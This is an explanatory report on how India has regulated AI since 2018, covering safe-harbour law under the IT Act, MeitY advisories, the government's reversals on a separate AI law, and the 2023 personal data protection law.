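# India's approach to AI regulation since 2018 and the causes of its reversals

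## How India makes rules for technology

India has no separate law on artificial intelligence (AI). The Union government, also called the Centre, governs AI mostly through the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), its main law on online activity, and through related rules and letters from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). Since 2018 the government has changed its position several times on whether AI needs binding rules of its own. In spring 2023 it told Parliament that it planned no law to regulate AI, but in mid-2023 it began promising to regulate it. In March 2024 MeitY told firms to get government permission before releasing untested AI models, then dropped the demand two weeks later. An official committee later advised that India did not need a separate AI law, but eight months after that, in July 2026, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan,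 said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer, *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, 2026).

None of these reversals changed a statute. The government made them in speeches, parliamentary answers and letters, which a ministry can issue in a day and withdraw almost as quickly.

### Who can make a binding rule

Only Parliament can pass a statute for the whole country, and it does little to slow a government that wants one. According to PRS Legislative Research (2026), an institute that tracks Indian lawmaking, Parliament passed 11 bills in its session of July and August 2026, although the Lok Sabha, the lower house, functioned for only 15% of its scheduled time. The delays come earlier, inside the government. When reporters asked Krishnan about the timing of an AI law, he said his officials could prepare a draft but he could not comment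 on when it would come out.

Rules that the government makes under a statute rank one step below it. Section 87 of the IT Act gives the Union government the power to make such rules, and MeitY exercises it without needing a vote in Parliament first. The process can be quick. The ministry notified new rules on AI-generated content on 10 February 2026 and they took effect on 20 February, as Bar and Bench reported in *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI generated content* (2026). Such rules bind firms just as the Act does, but if they go beyond the Act, a court can strike them down as *ultra vires*, meaning outside the ministry's powers.

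Besides MeitY, sectoral regulators such as the Reserve Bank of India, which oversees banking, have powers under their own statutes to bind the firms they supervise. The states can also legislate on the subjects the Constitution leaves to them.

The advisory ranks next in force. It is a letter in which a ministry tells firms how it expects them to behave, and it creates no legal duty, though it usually points to a rule that does. A guideline ranks lowest because it sets out good practice for everyone and carries no threat against any particular firm. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (MeitY drafting committee, 2025), the leading example, rely largely on voluntary measures. The IT Rules, the 2021 rules that set duties for online services, are fully binding even though their full title contains the words "Intermediary Guidelines".

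### Section 79 and safe harbour

Most of MeitY's power over technology firms depends on one provision of the IT Act, known as safe harbour. If a user posts a forged video of a politician, both the user and the website that carried it may have broken the law. A site with millions of users could not survive liability for everything they post. Parliament therefore amended the Act in 2008 to exempt "intermediaries" from liability for other people's material, as PRS Legislative Research recounts in its *Rules and Regulations Review*.

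An intermediary is anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or provides a service related to that record. Intermediaries include telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces, social networks and cyber cafes.

Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 sets the conditions for safe harbour. The service must either only provide access to a system that carries other people's material, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing its recipient, and selecting or modifying its content. In both cases it must also observe "due diligence" and follow any guidelines the government prescribes. It loses the protection if it helps or induces the unlawful act, or if it fails to remove unlawful material promptly after gaining actual knowledge of it or receiving notice from the government. If a service loses safe harbour, someone must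 still prove the underlying wrong, but the service can no longer defend itself by arguing that only its user was responsible.

The IT Rules spell out what due diligence involves, and Rule 3(1)(b) matters most for AI. It requires a platform to tell its users which kinds of content they may not post and, since an amendment in 2022, to make reasonable efforts to keep them from posting it. According to the lawyer Arya Tripathy's *Analysis – MEITY Advisory on AI Tools and Intermediaries* (2024), this includes obscene and defamatory material, content harmful to children, infringements of intellectual property, impersonation, misinformation and threats to the security of the state. The platform must also regularly remind users that they can lose access if they break these rules. An amendment in February 2026 raised the minimum frequency of these reminders from once a year to once every three months.

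Some of these items are easy to recognise. Others, misinformation above all, depend on who is judging.

### Why a firm obeys a letter that does not bind it

Advisories carry weight because "reasonable efforts" and "due diligence" have no fixed standard. For example, MeitY might write to a social network that it understands due diligence to include labelling AI-generated images. The letter wouldn't change the law. But if an unlabelled deepfake later did someone serious harm and the victim sued, the network would have to persuade a judge that it had been diligent, and the victim's lawyers would produce the letter. If the judge sided with the victim, other claimants could use the same argument about other posts. Labelling the images would cost the network much less than these lawsuits.

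Tripathy similarly concluded that the revised advisory of March 2024 might not be binding by itself, but that a firm that ignored it could end up in breach of the IT Rules. The law firm King Stubb & Kasiva says platforms that followed MeitY's advisories did so "on a risk-management basis". Firms also have little reason to fight the ministry in court. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence under India's IT Rules*, point out that a platform that contests whether the intermediary regime applies to it risks losing its safe harbour.

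ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) gives a less dramatic account, in which platforms could contest advisories or ignore them without consequence. This is legally correct, and it is compatible with the other view because firms fear a lawsuit even though it may never come. It is hard to know how often they quietly ignored an advisory.

The best evidence that MeitY's advisories lack legal force is the ministry's own attempt to give it to them. In a notice of 30 March 2026, *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments*, MeitY proposed a new Rule 3(4) that would make compliance with its advisories, directions and guidelines part of due diligence under section 79. Each one would have to be in writing, name its legal basis, specify whom it covers and be consistent with the Act. The ministry called the package "clarificatory and procedural" and gave the public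 until 14 April to comment. That description is hard to accept, because the rule would turn advisories that now lack legal force into conditions of safe harbour. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and civil society groups, objected in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Intermediary Guidelines* that the change would erase the difference between a lawful order and an administrative preference.

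In late August 2026 the rule was still a proposal, and an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might notify it separately from the rest of the package (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). Meanwhile, MeitY has kept writing letters, including one that called on platforms to share government takedown notices with the users affected (*Tell users about takedown notices*, Hindustan Times, 2026). In September 2026 the government also questioned whether Meta counted as an intermediary for the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram (*Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

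### Why a chatbot fits the category badly

This leverage depends on the firm having a safe harbour to lose. A chatbot company may not have one, because section 79 covers only third-party information, such as users' posts on a social network, and a chatbot composes its own answers.

The Governance Guidelines acknowledge that the definition of intermediary needs clarifying for systems that generate data from prompts or even autonomously, and that the immunity in section 79 would apparently not cover many AI systems that generate or modify content. They propose amending the IT Act. This is awkward because the Guidelines also find existing law adequate for many of the risks of AI.

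Rajkotwala and Ghopesh trace the difficulty to the words "that record" in the definition. An intermediary provides a service with respect to "that record", which implies that the record exists independently of the service. Some AI products meet this condition. When a user of the social network X tags the chatbot Grok under somebody's post, Grok responds to a post that already exists. Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus also meets it, because it answers questions about an existing product listing. A stand-alone chatbot does not, because it has only the user's prompt to work on, and the prompt exists to make the chatbot respond. If a prompt were enough, almost any software that takes input could claim safe harbour.

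One reply is to treat the user as the real author, since nothing appears until a person asks for it, and the AI model as a tool that merely facilitates the result. Rajkotwala and Ghopesh find support for this reading in the wording of the February 2026 rules. It works reasonably well when a user requests a specific fake image, but much less well when a chatbot invents a criminal record for a real person whom the user had only asked about.

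The first significant court ruling provisionally went against intermediary status. IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT left out links to its site. On 20 May 2026 the Calcutta High Court refused to order the links restored while the case continued. According to the law firm JSA's note *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026), the judge's first impression was that ChatGPT is an "originator", the IT Act's term for someone who generates or sends a message. The Act's definition of an originator excludes intermediaries, so a firm cannot be both for the same message. The judge called the question "complicated and vexed" and left it for trial with expert evidence, as SCC Online reports in *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?*. He also asked for AI liability to be addressed through legislation, "not only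 through Government Advisories".

OpenAI itself had argued that it was an originator, according to CyberPeace's *Who Owns Visibility in the AI Era?*, because an originator owes none of the duties in the IT Rules. But as an originator, it has no safe harbour for what its chatbot writes. This weakens MeitY's position, since a company that disclaims safe harbour has little reason to fear a letter threatening to remove it. Two years earlier, Tripathy had assumed that ChatGPT was an intermediary and that the March 2024 advisory applied to it directly.

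The government has not settled whether chatbots qualify as intermediaries. In July 2026 an opposition MP, identified in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* as Manish Tewari, asked whether they do and whether the government would issue separate guidelines for systems that generate content. *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reports that the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, answered that a chatbot's status depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs. He did not promise any separate guidelines.

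### What counts as a reversal, and what might explain one

A reversal is a public change by the Union government from one stated position on binding AI rules to an incompatible one. The ministry plainly reversed its position in March 2024, when it required permission and then dropped the requirement. A delay is not a reversal, and neither is a new binding rule on deepfakes from a government that declines to write a general AI law, because those two positions are compatible.

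The July 2026 change is a less clear reversal, but it still counts because the official answer to whether India needs an AI law went from no to probably yes. It was less startling than the headlines suggested, since the committee had written only that a separate law was unnecessary "at this stage". Krishnan also said that he and the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had always intended to look at regulation when the time was right.

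Five explanations deserve a test at each turn, and more than one may be true.

India may have reversed its positions because the state lacks regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, legal powers and money to make and enforce rules. The Guidelines committee cited "constraints on regulatory capacity" and wrote that officials often lack the technical grounding to manage AI's risks. The ministry's demand in March 2024 seems to fit this explanation. As Tripathy noted, India had no testing standard or recognised laboratory for judging whether a model was reliable, and the ministry had described no approval process. The explanation would be weaker if the government abandoned a rule it could enforce, or took on harder ones with no new staff. Capacity also changes slowly, so it cannot by itself explain a position that lasted two weeks.

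If industry pressure caused a reversal, firms should have objected first, and the government should then have retreated on the points they raised. A move towards rules that the large companies opposed would count against this explanation, as would a retreat that began before anyone complained. The evidence can be ambiguous. Tripathy attributes the revision of the March 2024 advisory to "public debate", which can include start-up founders, lawyers and civil society groups as well as the companies with lobbyists.

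Some Indian state holds an election almost every year, so a nearby vote is weak evidence that electoral politics caused a policy change. The content of a rule is better evidence. Khaitan & Co's *MeitY Advisory Kickstarts a New Regime for AI in India* linked the advisory of 1 March 2024 to the approaching general election, and the advisory did require platforms to guard the electoral process against AI tools. A Union measure that answered or pre-empted a state's law would be good evidence that federal politics played a part. A policy change far from any national vote, on a subject unrelated to elections and with no state forcing the issue, would suggest another cause.

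If the government makes policy to attract investment, it should loosen its rules when it is seeking money for data centres and AI companies, and officials should cite growth as the reason. The Guidelines committee did cite economic growth, calling it part of the "primary goal at this stage". The wish for investment does not easily explain why a government would move towards binding law while still seeking the same investors.

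When policy changes, the easiest explanation for officials to offer is an outside event, such as the arrival of a model with dangerous new abilities. In October 2026, Vaishnaw promised to publish a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by early December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced models, as Hindustan Times reported in *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). That may well be true, but it is also a convenient explanation for a missed deadline. Matching dates and officials' statements are some evidence that an event caused a change. The stronger test is whether comparable events at other times left policy unchanged. If they did, something else must have made the government ready to act.

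## Strategy papers and the first change of position, 2018 to mid-2023

The Union government's first AI policies came from NITI Aayog, its policy think tank, which can advise but cannot make binding rules. For five years NITI Aayog wrote mainly about how the state could promote AI and left legislation for later. In April 2023 MeitY told Parliament that the government was not considering an AI law, but within six weeks the IT minister was discussing what such a law might cover.

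### The 2018 strategy

In his 2018–19 budget speech, the finance minister asked NITI Aayog to set up a national AI programme. In June 2018 NITI Aayog published a discussion paper, the *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, which focused on healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and infrastructure, and transport.

NITI Aayog picked these sectors because it doubted that the market would serve them well. For example, a company that builds a tool to spot crop disease from a phone photograph would sell it to small farmers who can pay very little, and some of the benefit would go to neighbours whose fields stay healthy. The company might never recover its costs, even though the country would be better off with the tool. NITI Aayog argued that farming needed sustained government intervention for reasons like these, and that policy should aim at "optimisation of social goods,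 rather than maximisation of topline growth".

NITI Aayog therefore wanted the state to facilitate and promote AI, and to own parts of the system where necessary, without crowding out private firms. Its plans included research centres, fellowships, a shared cloud computing platform called AIRAWAT and an online marketplace for data and models. It accepted that India was some distance behind the leading countries, and hoped to adapt their technology to Indian needs and offer the results to other developing economies.

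In *NITI Aayog Discussion Paper*, the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research group, criticised the strategy's choice of sectors. It said the strategy ignored defence in a year when India was chairing international talks on lethal autonomous weapons. It also found nothing on how AI could help disabled people, a subject that an earlier government task force had made one of its ten priorities.

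The chapter on ethics, privacy and security runs to only five pages. NITI Aayog suggested an ethics council at each of the new research centres, but these councils would not have covered most of the companies selling AI. For privacy, it wanted a data protection law, extra rules for particular industries and self-regulation by developers. A committee under the former judge B.N. Srikrishna was then working on the law.

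Its most detailed legal proposal concerned liability. NITI Aayog preferred a negligence test to strict liability. If a hospital's diagnostic software missed a tumour, the patient would have to show that the developer had been careless, whereas under strict liability the developer would have to pay however careful it had been. Developers that had taken proper steps to design, test, monitor and improve a product would also get a "safe harbour" limiting their liability. Unlike the safe harbour in section 79 of the IT Act, this one would have covered harm done by a developer's own system.

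The idea was not adopted. Six years later, *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu 2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India based on 17 anonymous interviews, reported that several experts still thought Indian law needed a significant update to settle who is liable for AI.

### The dispute over money and control

NITI Aayog had deliberately left costs out of the strategy. By 2019 it was asking for Rs 7,500 crore (about a billion dollars at the time) over three years, as Roychoudhury and Alawadhi reported in *Finance ministry clears NITI Aayog's artificial intelligence proposal*. The money would pay for five basic research centres, 20 applied centres and AIRAWAT.

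MeitY saw much of this as its own responsibility. At a meeting between ministries, its officials objected that the plan overlapped with work they were already doing, according to Electronics B2B. MeitY also sent its own Rs 400 crore proposal to the finance ministry's expenditure committee. A NITI Aayog official told reporters that AI "cannot be a monopoly of one ministry", according to Entrackr.

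The government referred the dispute to a four-member committee under its principal scientific adviser, K. VijayRaghavan, and told it to remove duplication and decide each agency's role. Inc42's *Govt Appoints New Committee To Resolve NITI, MeitY’s Conflict Over AI Mission* lists the other members as the heads of the science department and the two agencies in dispute.

The expenditure committee cleared Rs 7,000 crore for the AI plan, most of what NITI Aayog wanted, but MeitY was to anchor the project, according to Electronics For You's *Finance Ministry Finally Clears NITI Aayog’s Rs 7,000 Cr AI Plan*. The plan still needed the Cabinet's approval.

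MeitY eventually won control. Around the start of 2022, the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank, wrote that MeitY was stepping up as the "nodal agency" for AI, the ministry that leads for the whole government (ORF). In March 2024, the Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a large national programme, and put MeitY in charge of it.

The outcome mattered for regulation as well as for spending. NITI Aayog had done most of the thinking about AI rules but had no power to make them. MeitY could make rules under the IT Act but had no particular stake in NITI Aayog's ideas.

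### Principles for responsible AI

In February 2021, NITI Aayog published the *Approach Document for India*, the first part of a series on responsible AI. It set out seven principles: safety and reliability, equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination, privacy and security, transparency, accountability, and the "protection and reinforcement of positive human values".

NITI Aayog derived these principles from the Constitution. It cited the rights to equality (Article 14) and non-discrimination (Articles 15 and 16); the right to life (Article 21), which courts have read to include privacy and healthcare; and the state's duty to reduce economic inequality (Article 38). It also relied on "constitutional morality", the doctrine that the Constitution's values protect even minorities that most of society disapproves of. The Supreme Court applied that doctrine in *Navtej Johar*, the 2018 case that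 decriminalised gay sex.

This foundation is weaker than it looks, because fundamental rights bind mainly the state. They would help a widow whose pension a government algorithm had wrongly stopped, but would do much less for a shopkeeper denied a loan by a private lender's algorithm. Article 38 guides policy but can't be enforced in court. Most of the principles would have needed a statute to bind private firms, and NITI Aayog acknowledged that India had no overarching law specific to AI. The seventh principle would have been hard to enforce even with a statute. Under it, AI should "not disturb in any way social harmony in community relationships", and an accurate answer about a religious dispute could violate that.

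NITI Aayog also limited the paper to "narrow AI", meaning systems built for specific tasks. This was reasonable in early 2021, but when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the government's only general principles for AI came from a study of tools such as cancer screening and crowd monitoring.

The second *Approach Document for India* (Satish and Syal, 2021) dealt with how to apply the principles. NITI Aayog had circulated a draft for comment until January 2021 under the title *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*. The final version, published in August, replaced "enforcement" with "operationalizing" in its title. It recommended regulation in proportion to risk. The government should consider closer scrutiny and compulsory safeguards where a system could violate fundamental rights or was very likely to cause harm. Developers of low-risk systems could regulate themselves. Where nobody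 yet knew the risk, regulators could allow a limited trial, or "sandbox", and watch the results.

Satish and Syal cited the risk-based AI regulation that the European Commission had proposed four months earlier. Instead of a similar general law, they wanted existing sectoral regulators to supervise AI in their own industries for now, and thought legislation might be needed later as high-risk uses matured. Some regulators had already started. In 2019 the securities regulator, SEBI, told brokers and mutual funds to report the AI systems they used so that it could build an inventory.

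To coordinate all this, Satish and Syal proposed an independent Council for Ethics and Technology, whose members would include computer scientists, lawyers, social scientists, industry representatives and a national security expert. The Council would advise ministries on all digital technology, help them draft laws, and keep state policies consistent with one another. Telangana and Tamil Nadu already had their own AI frameworks. The Council would have no power to license products or fine companies, and Satish and Syal were anxious to keep it from becoming "another layer of unnecessary supervision".

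In 2022 NITI Aayog applied the principles to facial recognition in a discussion paper that CeRAI, a research centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists as the third part of the series. Facial recognition was a sensible test case because the state is a major user of it, so the constitutional rights apply directly, and because Satish and Syal had warned that even the most sophisticated systems could be biased. But the paper did not settle the matter, and in 2024 an activist told Mohanty and Sahu that the government's own use of AI required "immediate intervention" and called for a review of facial recognition in public services.

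The government never created the Council. Mohanty and Sahu report that by late 2024 it had given part of the intended job, consulting ministries and offering "strategic guidance" on AI regulation, to the principal scientific adviser's office. Other proposals made more progress. Parliament passed a data protection law in 2023, and the IndiaAI Mission revived the plans for public computing power and datasets. The government also came to prefer regulation in proportion to risk, which both the IT minister and the ministry's top civil servant supported. But it had still not decided which uses of AI were high-risk, and Mohanty and Sahu found no credible Indian classification based on evidence of harm.

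### From no law to a promised law

Parliament began asking about regulation roughly four months after ChatGPT's public release. In early April 2023, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, answered a question in the upper house about deepfakes. *Rules on AI cast specific obligation on intermediaries for safeguarding users* (Bhattacharjee, 2023) reports that he pointed to the duties existing rules placed on intermediaries.

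On 5 April his senior, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the lower house a broader answer. He acknowledged ethical concerns and risks, and mentioned NITI Aayog's papers on responsible AI. But he wrote that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", as Business Standard reported.

He gave this answer days after Sridhar Vembu, the head of the software company Zoho, had written to the government asking for immediate action to regulate AI, according to Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI*. In an open letter quoted by Telematics Wire, Vembu and his co-signatories warned of "potentially catastrophic" consequences for humanity and of millions of lost jobs.

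Vaishnaw's position lasted less than six weeks. On 16 May he said the government was considering a regulatory framework to address biased algorithms and copyright on platforms such as ChatGPT. India would draft any law with like-minded countries, according to The Times of India's *India for international framework to regulate AI platforms like ChatGPT* (2023).

Chandrasekhar went further, saying that month that a draft of the Digital India Act, the government's planned replacement for the IT Act, would come out in June. He indicated that Parliament would pass it by its winter session, according to WebJosh's *Digital India Bill draft to be released in June*. On 9 June he said that the government would regulate AI to protect "digital citizens", according to Business Today's *‘Will regulate AI,' says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar on Digital India Bill* (2023).

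Chandrasekhar described the approach as regulation "through the prism of user harm". A law of this kind forbids specific harms without restricting the technology itself. For instance, it would not stop a company from building voice-cloning software, but it could forbid using the software to impersonate a customer and empty a bank account. He talked of declaring "no go areas" and said he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies, according to BW Businessworld. He didn't think AI would threaten jobs in the next few years, though it might after five to seven (Udayavani's *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023)).

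These statements can be reconciled with the April answer. A government can decline to restrict the *growth* of AI and still punish people who do harm with it, and the Digital India Act was to be a general internet law with a part on AI. MeitY had published a blueprint for the Act around the time of the April answer, and Mohanty and Sahu note that the blueprint already mentioned "regulation of high-risk AI systems". On this reading, MeitY never changed its mind but described its plans carelessly.

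But Vaishnaw had also ruled out "bringing a law", and in May he was discussing the contents of one. AsiaGlobal Online's *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence* called the change a U-turn and dated it to June, when Chandrasekhar was making his promises. The May statement is better evidence of a reversal than those promises, because it came from the minister who had signed the April answer. The stated position had changed, but there was no bill.

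MeitY's slide presentation on the proposed Act, *Digital India Act (2023)*, blamed the internet for harms ranging from misinformation to unfair trade practices and set out the limitations of the IT Act. The new Act would establish principles, and the ministry would write the detailed rules later. The draft promised for June did not appear. By November 2024 MeitY was considering amendments to the IT Act instead, which Mohanty and Sahu say would take less time than a new statute.

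### The telecom regulator's proposal

On 20 July 2023 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) made the most ambitious proposal of the period, an independent statutory body called the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority of India. TRAI wanted the government to create it "immediately", according to Telangana Today's *TRAI moots setting up of statutory authority immediately* (2023). The authority would write regulations on the responsible use of AI in every sector. High-risk uses that directly affected people would carry legally binding obligations, according to The Legal 500.

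In June 2019 the Department of Telecommunications had asked TRAI for advice on using AI to improve service quality, radio spectrum management and network security, not for a framework covering every industry. TRAI explained in its *Recommendations on Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Telecommunication Sector* (2023) that designing a framework for telecoms alone would not be sensible, because AI would affect every industry.

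TRAI took four years to reply. It published a consultation paper in August 2022, received comments from 22 organisations and individuals, and held an online public discussion in February 2023. Many commenters did not want a precise definition of AI, because they thought it was too early for one or feared that a definition would cover more technology than intended.

TRAI was in a weak position to promote its proposal. It could only make recommendations, and it wanted MeitY to become the administrative ministry for AI while MeitY was expected to put similar rules into its own Digital India Bill, as Broadcast and CableSat pointed out. TRAI was in effect asking MeitY to share rule-making with a new authority that another department's regulator had designed. The government did not set up the authority, even though Vaishnaw headed both the telecom department and MeitY.

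### Why the position changed

Outside events explain the timing best. The main change between 5 April and 16 May was in what other governments were saying. Vaishnaw explained that "the whole world is looking at what should be the framework" and cited concern among the G7 group of rich democracies. Four days later the G7's leaders called for inclusive AI governance, according to a digest from the Carnegie Endowment. The arrival of ChatGPT was not the decisive event, since it was already famous when Vaishnaw ruled out a law. Vembu had also warned the government about catastrophe by then.

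Chandrasekhar instead cited the testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had asked the US Congress to limit the AI industry. Altman testified on 16 May, the same day Vaishnaw spoke, so his testimony can hardly have caused the change. It probably made the change easier to defend, because a minister who wanted to please technology companies could now say that the most famous of them was asking for rules.

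TRAI's proposal fits this explanation less well. TRAI began its inquiry in 2019 and had consulted on AI in every sector three months before ChatGPT's release, so at least one part of the Indian state had been moving towards binding rules for its own reasons.

The government's wish for investment explains its April answer better than it explains the June reversal. MeitY called AI strategic for the country and its technology sector, according to Lokmat Times' *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country* (2023), and Vaishnaw predicted a "kinetic effect" on entrepreneurship. Nothing suggests that the government wanted growth less in June. At most, this motive explains why Chandrasekhar promised to regulate harm and kept reassuring companies that he did not like regulating technology.

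There is little sign that industry pressure caused the change. Vembu asked for regulation and the government turned him down. Most companies would not have wanted the law that ministers then promised. In 2024, none of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu interviewed supported a separate AI law. Technology companies had good access to policymakers. NITI Aayog thanked Nvidia, Intel, IBM and Accenture for their help with the 2018 strategy, and Microsoft and Google for theirs in 2021. This access may well have encouraged NITI Aayog to favour self-regulation, but it was just as good before the reversal as after it.

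Electoral and federal politics explain even less of the change in position. The general election was a year away, and ministers were talking about bias, copyright and user harm rather than election campaigns. Telangana and Tamil Nadu had adopted their AI frameworks years earlier, and neither Vaishnaw nor Chandrasekhar presented the new law as a response to them.

Limited capacity may help explain why so little followed, though it cannot explain why a minister changed his mind in six weeks. Replacing the IT Act meant rewriting the law for the whole internet, and Chandrasekhar had allowed only a few months for it. TRAI attributed its delay to the difficulty of studying a technology that was still evolving, and it had sent officers on AI training courses while it worked.

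Mohanty and Sahu favour a cause outside these five. They write that the government's approach was fragmented because people inside it disagreed. MeitY preferred a light touch, while an official involved in framing AI policy told them that the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks. They conducted their interviews in 2024, when a later episode was still recent, so this is only indirect evidence about 2023. But their explanation fits the dispute of 2019 and an exchange in Parliament on 24 July 2023, four days after TRAI had called for a statutory authority. An MP asked whether the government had assessed the effect of AI such as ChatGPT on Indian workers. The Ministry of Planning replied by citing NITI Aayog's work from 2018, according to SFLC.in's *A Compilation of Parliamentary Questions during Monsoon Session 2023*.

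## The personal data law and what it means for AI, 2017 to 2026

The government introduced a bill on personal data on 3 August 2023, and Parliament passed it almost immediately. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (the DPDP Act) was the first general Indian statute on how anyone may use data about identifiable people. It is not specifically about AI, but it matters for AI because companies train models on enormous quantities of text and images, much of it containing such data. The government took six years and four drafts to produce the Act, and most of it was still not in force in December 2026.

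### The privacy judgment and the drafts that followed

In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled in *Puttaswamy v. Union of India* that the right to life includes a right to privacy, which covers personal information. Burman (2023), in *Understanding India's New Data Protection Law*, points out that the court did not define the scope of this right or say how to protect it. Malhotra recounts in *India's new data protection law* that the judges wanted the government to write a statute after "carefully balancing" privacy against the state's legitimate concerns.

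MeitY had already asked Srikrishna's committee to draft a data protection law. In July 2018 the committee published a bill modelled largely on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies would generally need a person's consent to use her data, and a new Data Protection Authority would supervise them. The bill exempted security agencies from most of the duties, but only if a law authorised their use of the data and that use was necessary and proportionate.

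The government's own bill followed in December 2019. It kept the Authority, which could write regulations, investigate companies and fine them. Burman thinks the Authority would have had wider rule-making powers than its European counterparts. The bill also added powers for the government to exempt its own agencies by executive order and to make companies hand over data that identified nobody, such as a taxi app's anonymised trip records. Srikrishna warned that the exemption could turn India into an "Orwellian state".

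A parliamentary committee spent two years on the 2019 bill and wanted to widen it further. In August 2022 the government withdrew the bill, citing the committee's 81 proposed amendments, and in November it published a much simpler draft. In *Resisting the Leviathan*, Burman (2022) called the new draft a significant improvement. He objected to the 2019 bill partly because India had never run a data protection law, and he thought an inexperienced regulator with such wide powers might easily regulate far too much or too little.

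The simpler law gave individuals fewer protections. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023*, a brief by Surya for PRS Legislative Research, lists what had been dropped since 2019, including the right to move one's data to another company and the right to be forgotten. For AI, the biggest loss was probably the provision on harm. The 2019 bill defined harm to include discriminatory treatment and would have let victims claim compensation. If a hiring algorithm had used a woman's personal data to reject her because of her caste, she could have sued for compensation. Under the Act, the company may have to pay a penalty, but the money goes to the government.

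The exemption for the state survived every draft and grew wider. Section 17(2)(a) lets the Union government exempt any agency it names from the whole Act, on grounds such as security and public order, and the text does not require the exemption to be necessary or proportionate. Surya warns that an agency could use it to build a "360-degree profile" of a citizen. Malhotra, a lawyer at the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the surveillance powers this gave the government. Section 17(1)(c) already frees criminal investigations from the consent rules, so the wider exemption isn't needed for the reason its defenders usually give, that the police can't ask a suspect for consent. Burman concludes that Parliament must have wanted certain agencies outside the law. The police and intelligence services gained most from the wider exemption and had little need to lobby for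 it in public.

### The fight over where data is kept

Companies and foreign governments cared more about data localisation, the requirement to keep data inside the country. Srikrishna's 2018 draft would have made companies store a copy of all personal data in India and keep "critical" data only there. His committee argued that this would help the police obtain evidence and help India build an AI industry. The Reserve Bank had already ordered payment companies to store their Indian data only in India.

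Some Indian businesses supported data localisation. Mukesh Ambani, whose Reliance group was building a large internet business, told the prime minister, Narendra Modi, at a summit in January 2019 that Indians should own and control Indian data. American companies did not want to pay for duplicate servers, and their government supported them. In October 2018 Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner wrote to Modi asking him to soften his position, and US trade officials listed localisation as a barrier to digital trade. But Nasscom, which represents India's software companies, also opposed strict localisation, because its members earn much of their income by processing other countries' data.

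Each version of the law had looser rules on storing and transferring data than the last. The 2019 bill required local storage only for sensitive and critical data. The 2022 draft dropped this requirement and allowed transfers to countries that the government approved. The 2023 Act allows transfers to any country that the government hasn't restricted, though stricter rules, such as the Reserve Bank's, still apply.

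One would expect this if industry pressure and the wish for foreign investment were driving policy. The timing also fits, but it does not show which mattered more, because the companies that lobbied were also the ones India hoped would invest.

Their victory was also incomplete, because in November 2025 the government brought localisation back through MeitY's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025). Rule 13 lets it stop the largest data holders from sending certain categories of personal data abroad, if a committee of its own officials and anyone else it appoints recommends those categories. If it chose conversations with chatbots, a large American AI company might have to run its Indian service entirely from Indian data centres. Parliament had dropped localisation as a general duty, but the ministry can now impose it when it likes, which investors may find harder to plan for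 than a fixed rule.

### What the Act requires of AI companies

The main duties fall on a "data fiduciary", anyone who decides why and how to process personal data. A data fiduciary may process a person's data only with that person's consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" listed in section 7.

Consent must be specific and informed, and it covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. Suppose a patient tells a medical app about her symptoms so that it can find her a doctor. The company may not use her messages to train a diagnostic model unless it told her about that purpose and she agreed. She can later withdraw her consent, and the company must then stop processing her data within a reasonable time, though its earlier processing remains lawful. The Act does not settle whether the company must retrain a model already trained on her messages.

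The legitimate uses include medical emergencies, court orders, state benefits and employment. An employer could probably use AI to watch for leaks of trade secrets without its staff's consent, because section 7 covers protecting an employer from loss. Indian law has no equivalent of the GDPR's "legitimate interests" ground, which lets a European company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests. Indian law is therefore stricter in this respect for AI developers, who rely heavily on that ground in Europe.

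A company that uses personal data to make a decision about someone must ensure that the data is complete, accurate and consistent, which would apply to a lender that scores borrowers with AI. A company must also get a parent's verifiable consent before it processes the data of anyone under 18, and may not track children's behaviour. The rules exempt schools that track pupils for educational activities, but have no similar exemption for a general chatbot that a 16-year-old uses for homework.

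The government can impose further duties on "significant data fiduciaries", which it selects by criteria such as the volume and sensitivity of their data and the risk to electoral democracy. These fiduciaries must appoint a data protection officer in India and pay for an audit and an impact assessment every year. Rule 13 also requires them to check that their "algorithmic software" is not likely to endanger the rights of the people whose data they handle. This is the closest the data law comes to a safety test for AI, but because it concerns only those people's rights, it would not cover a model that helped a stranger design a weapon.

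Government departments face looser rules even without a special exemption. A department that holds a woman's data because she applied for a maternity benefit may use it to check whether she qualifies for other benefits, and it need not delete the data afterwards. Burman worries that officials could combine databases in this way. Combined databases would help AI systems that look for fraud or predict who needs help.

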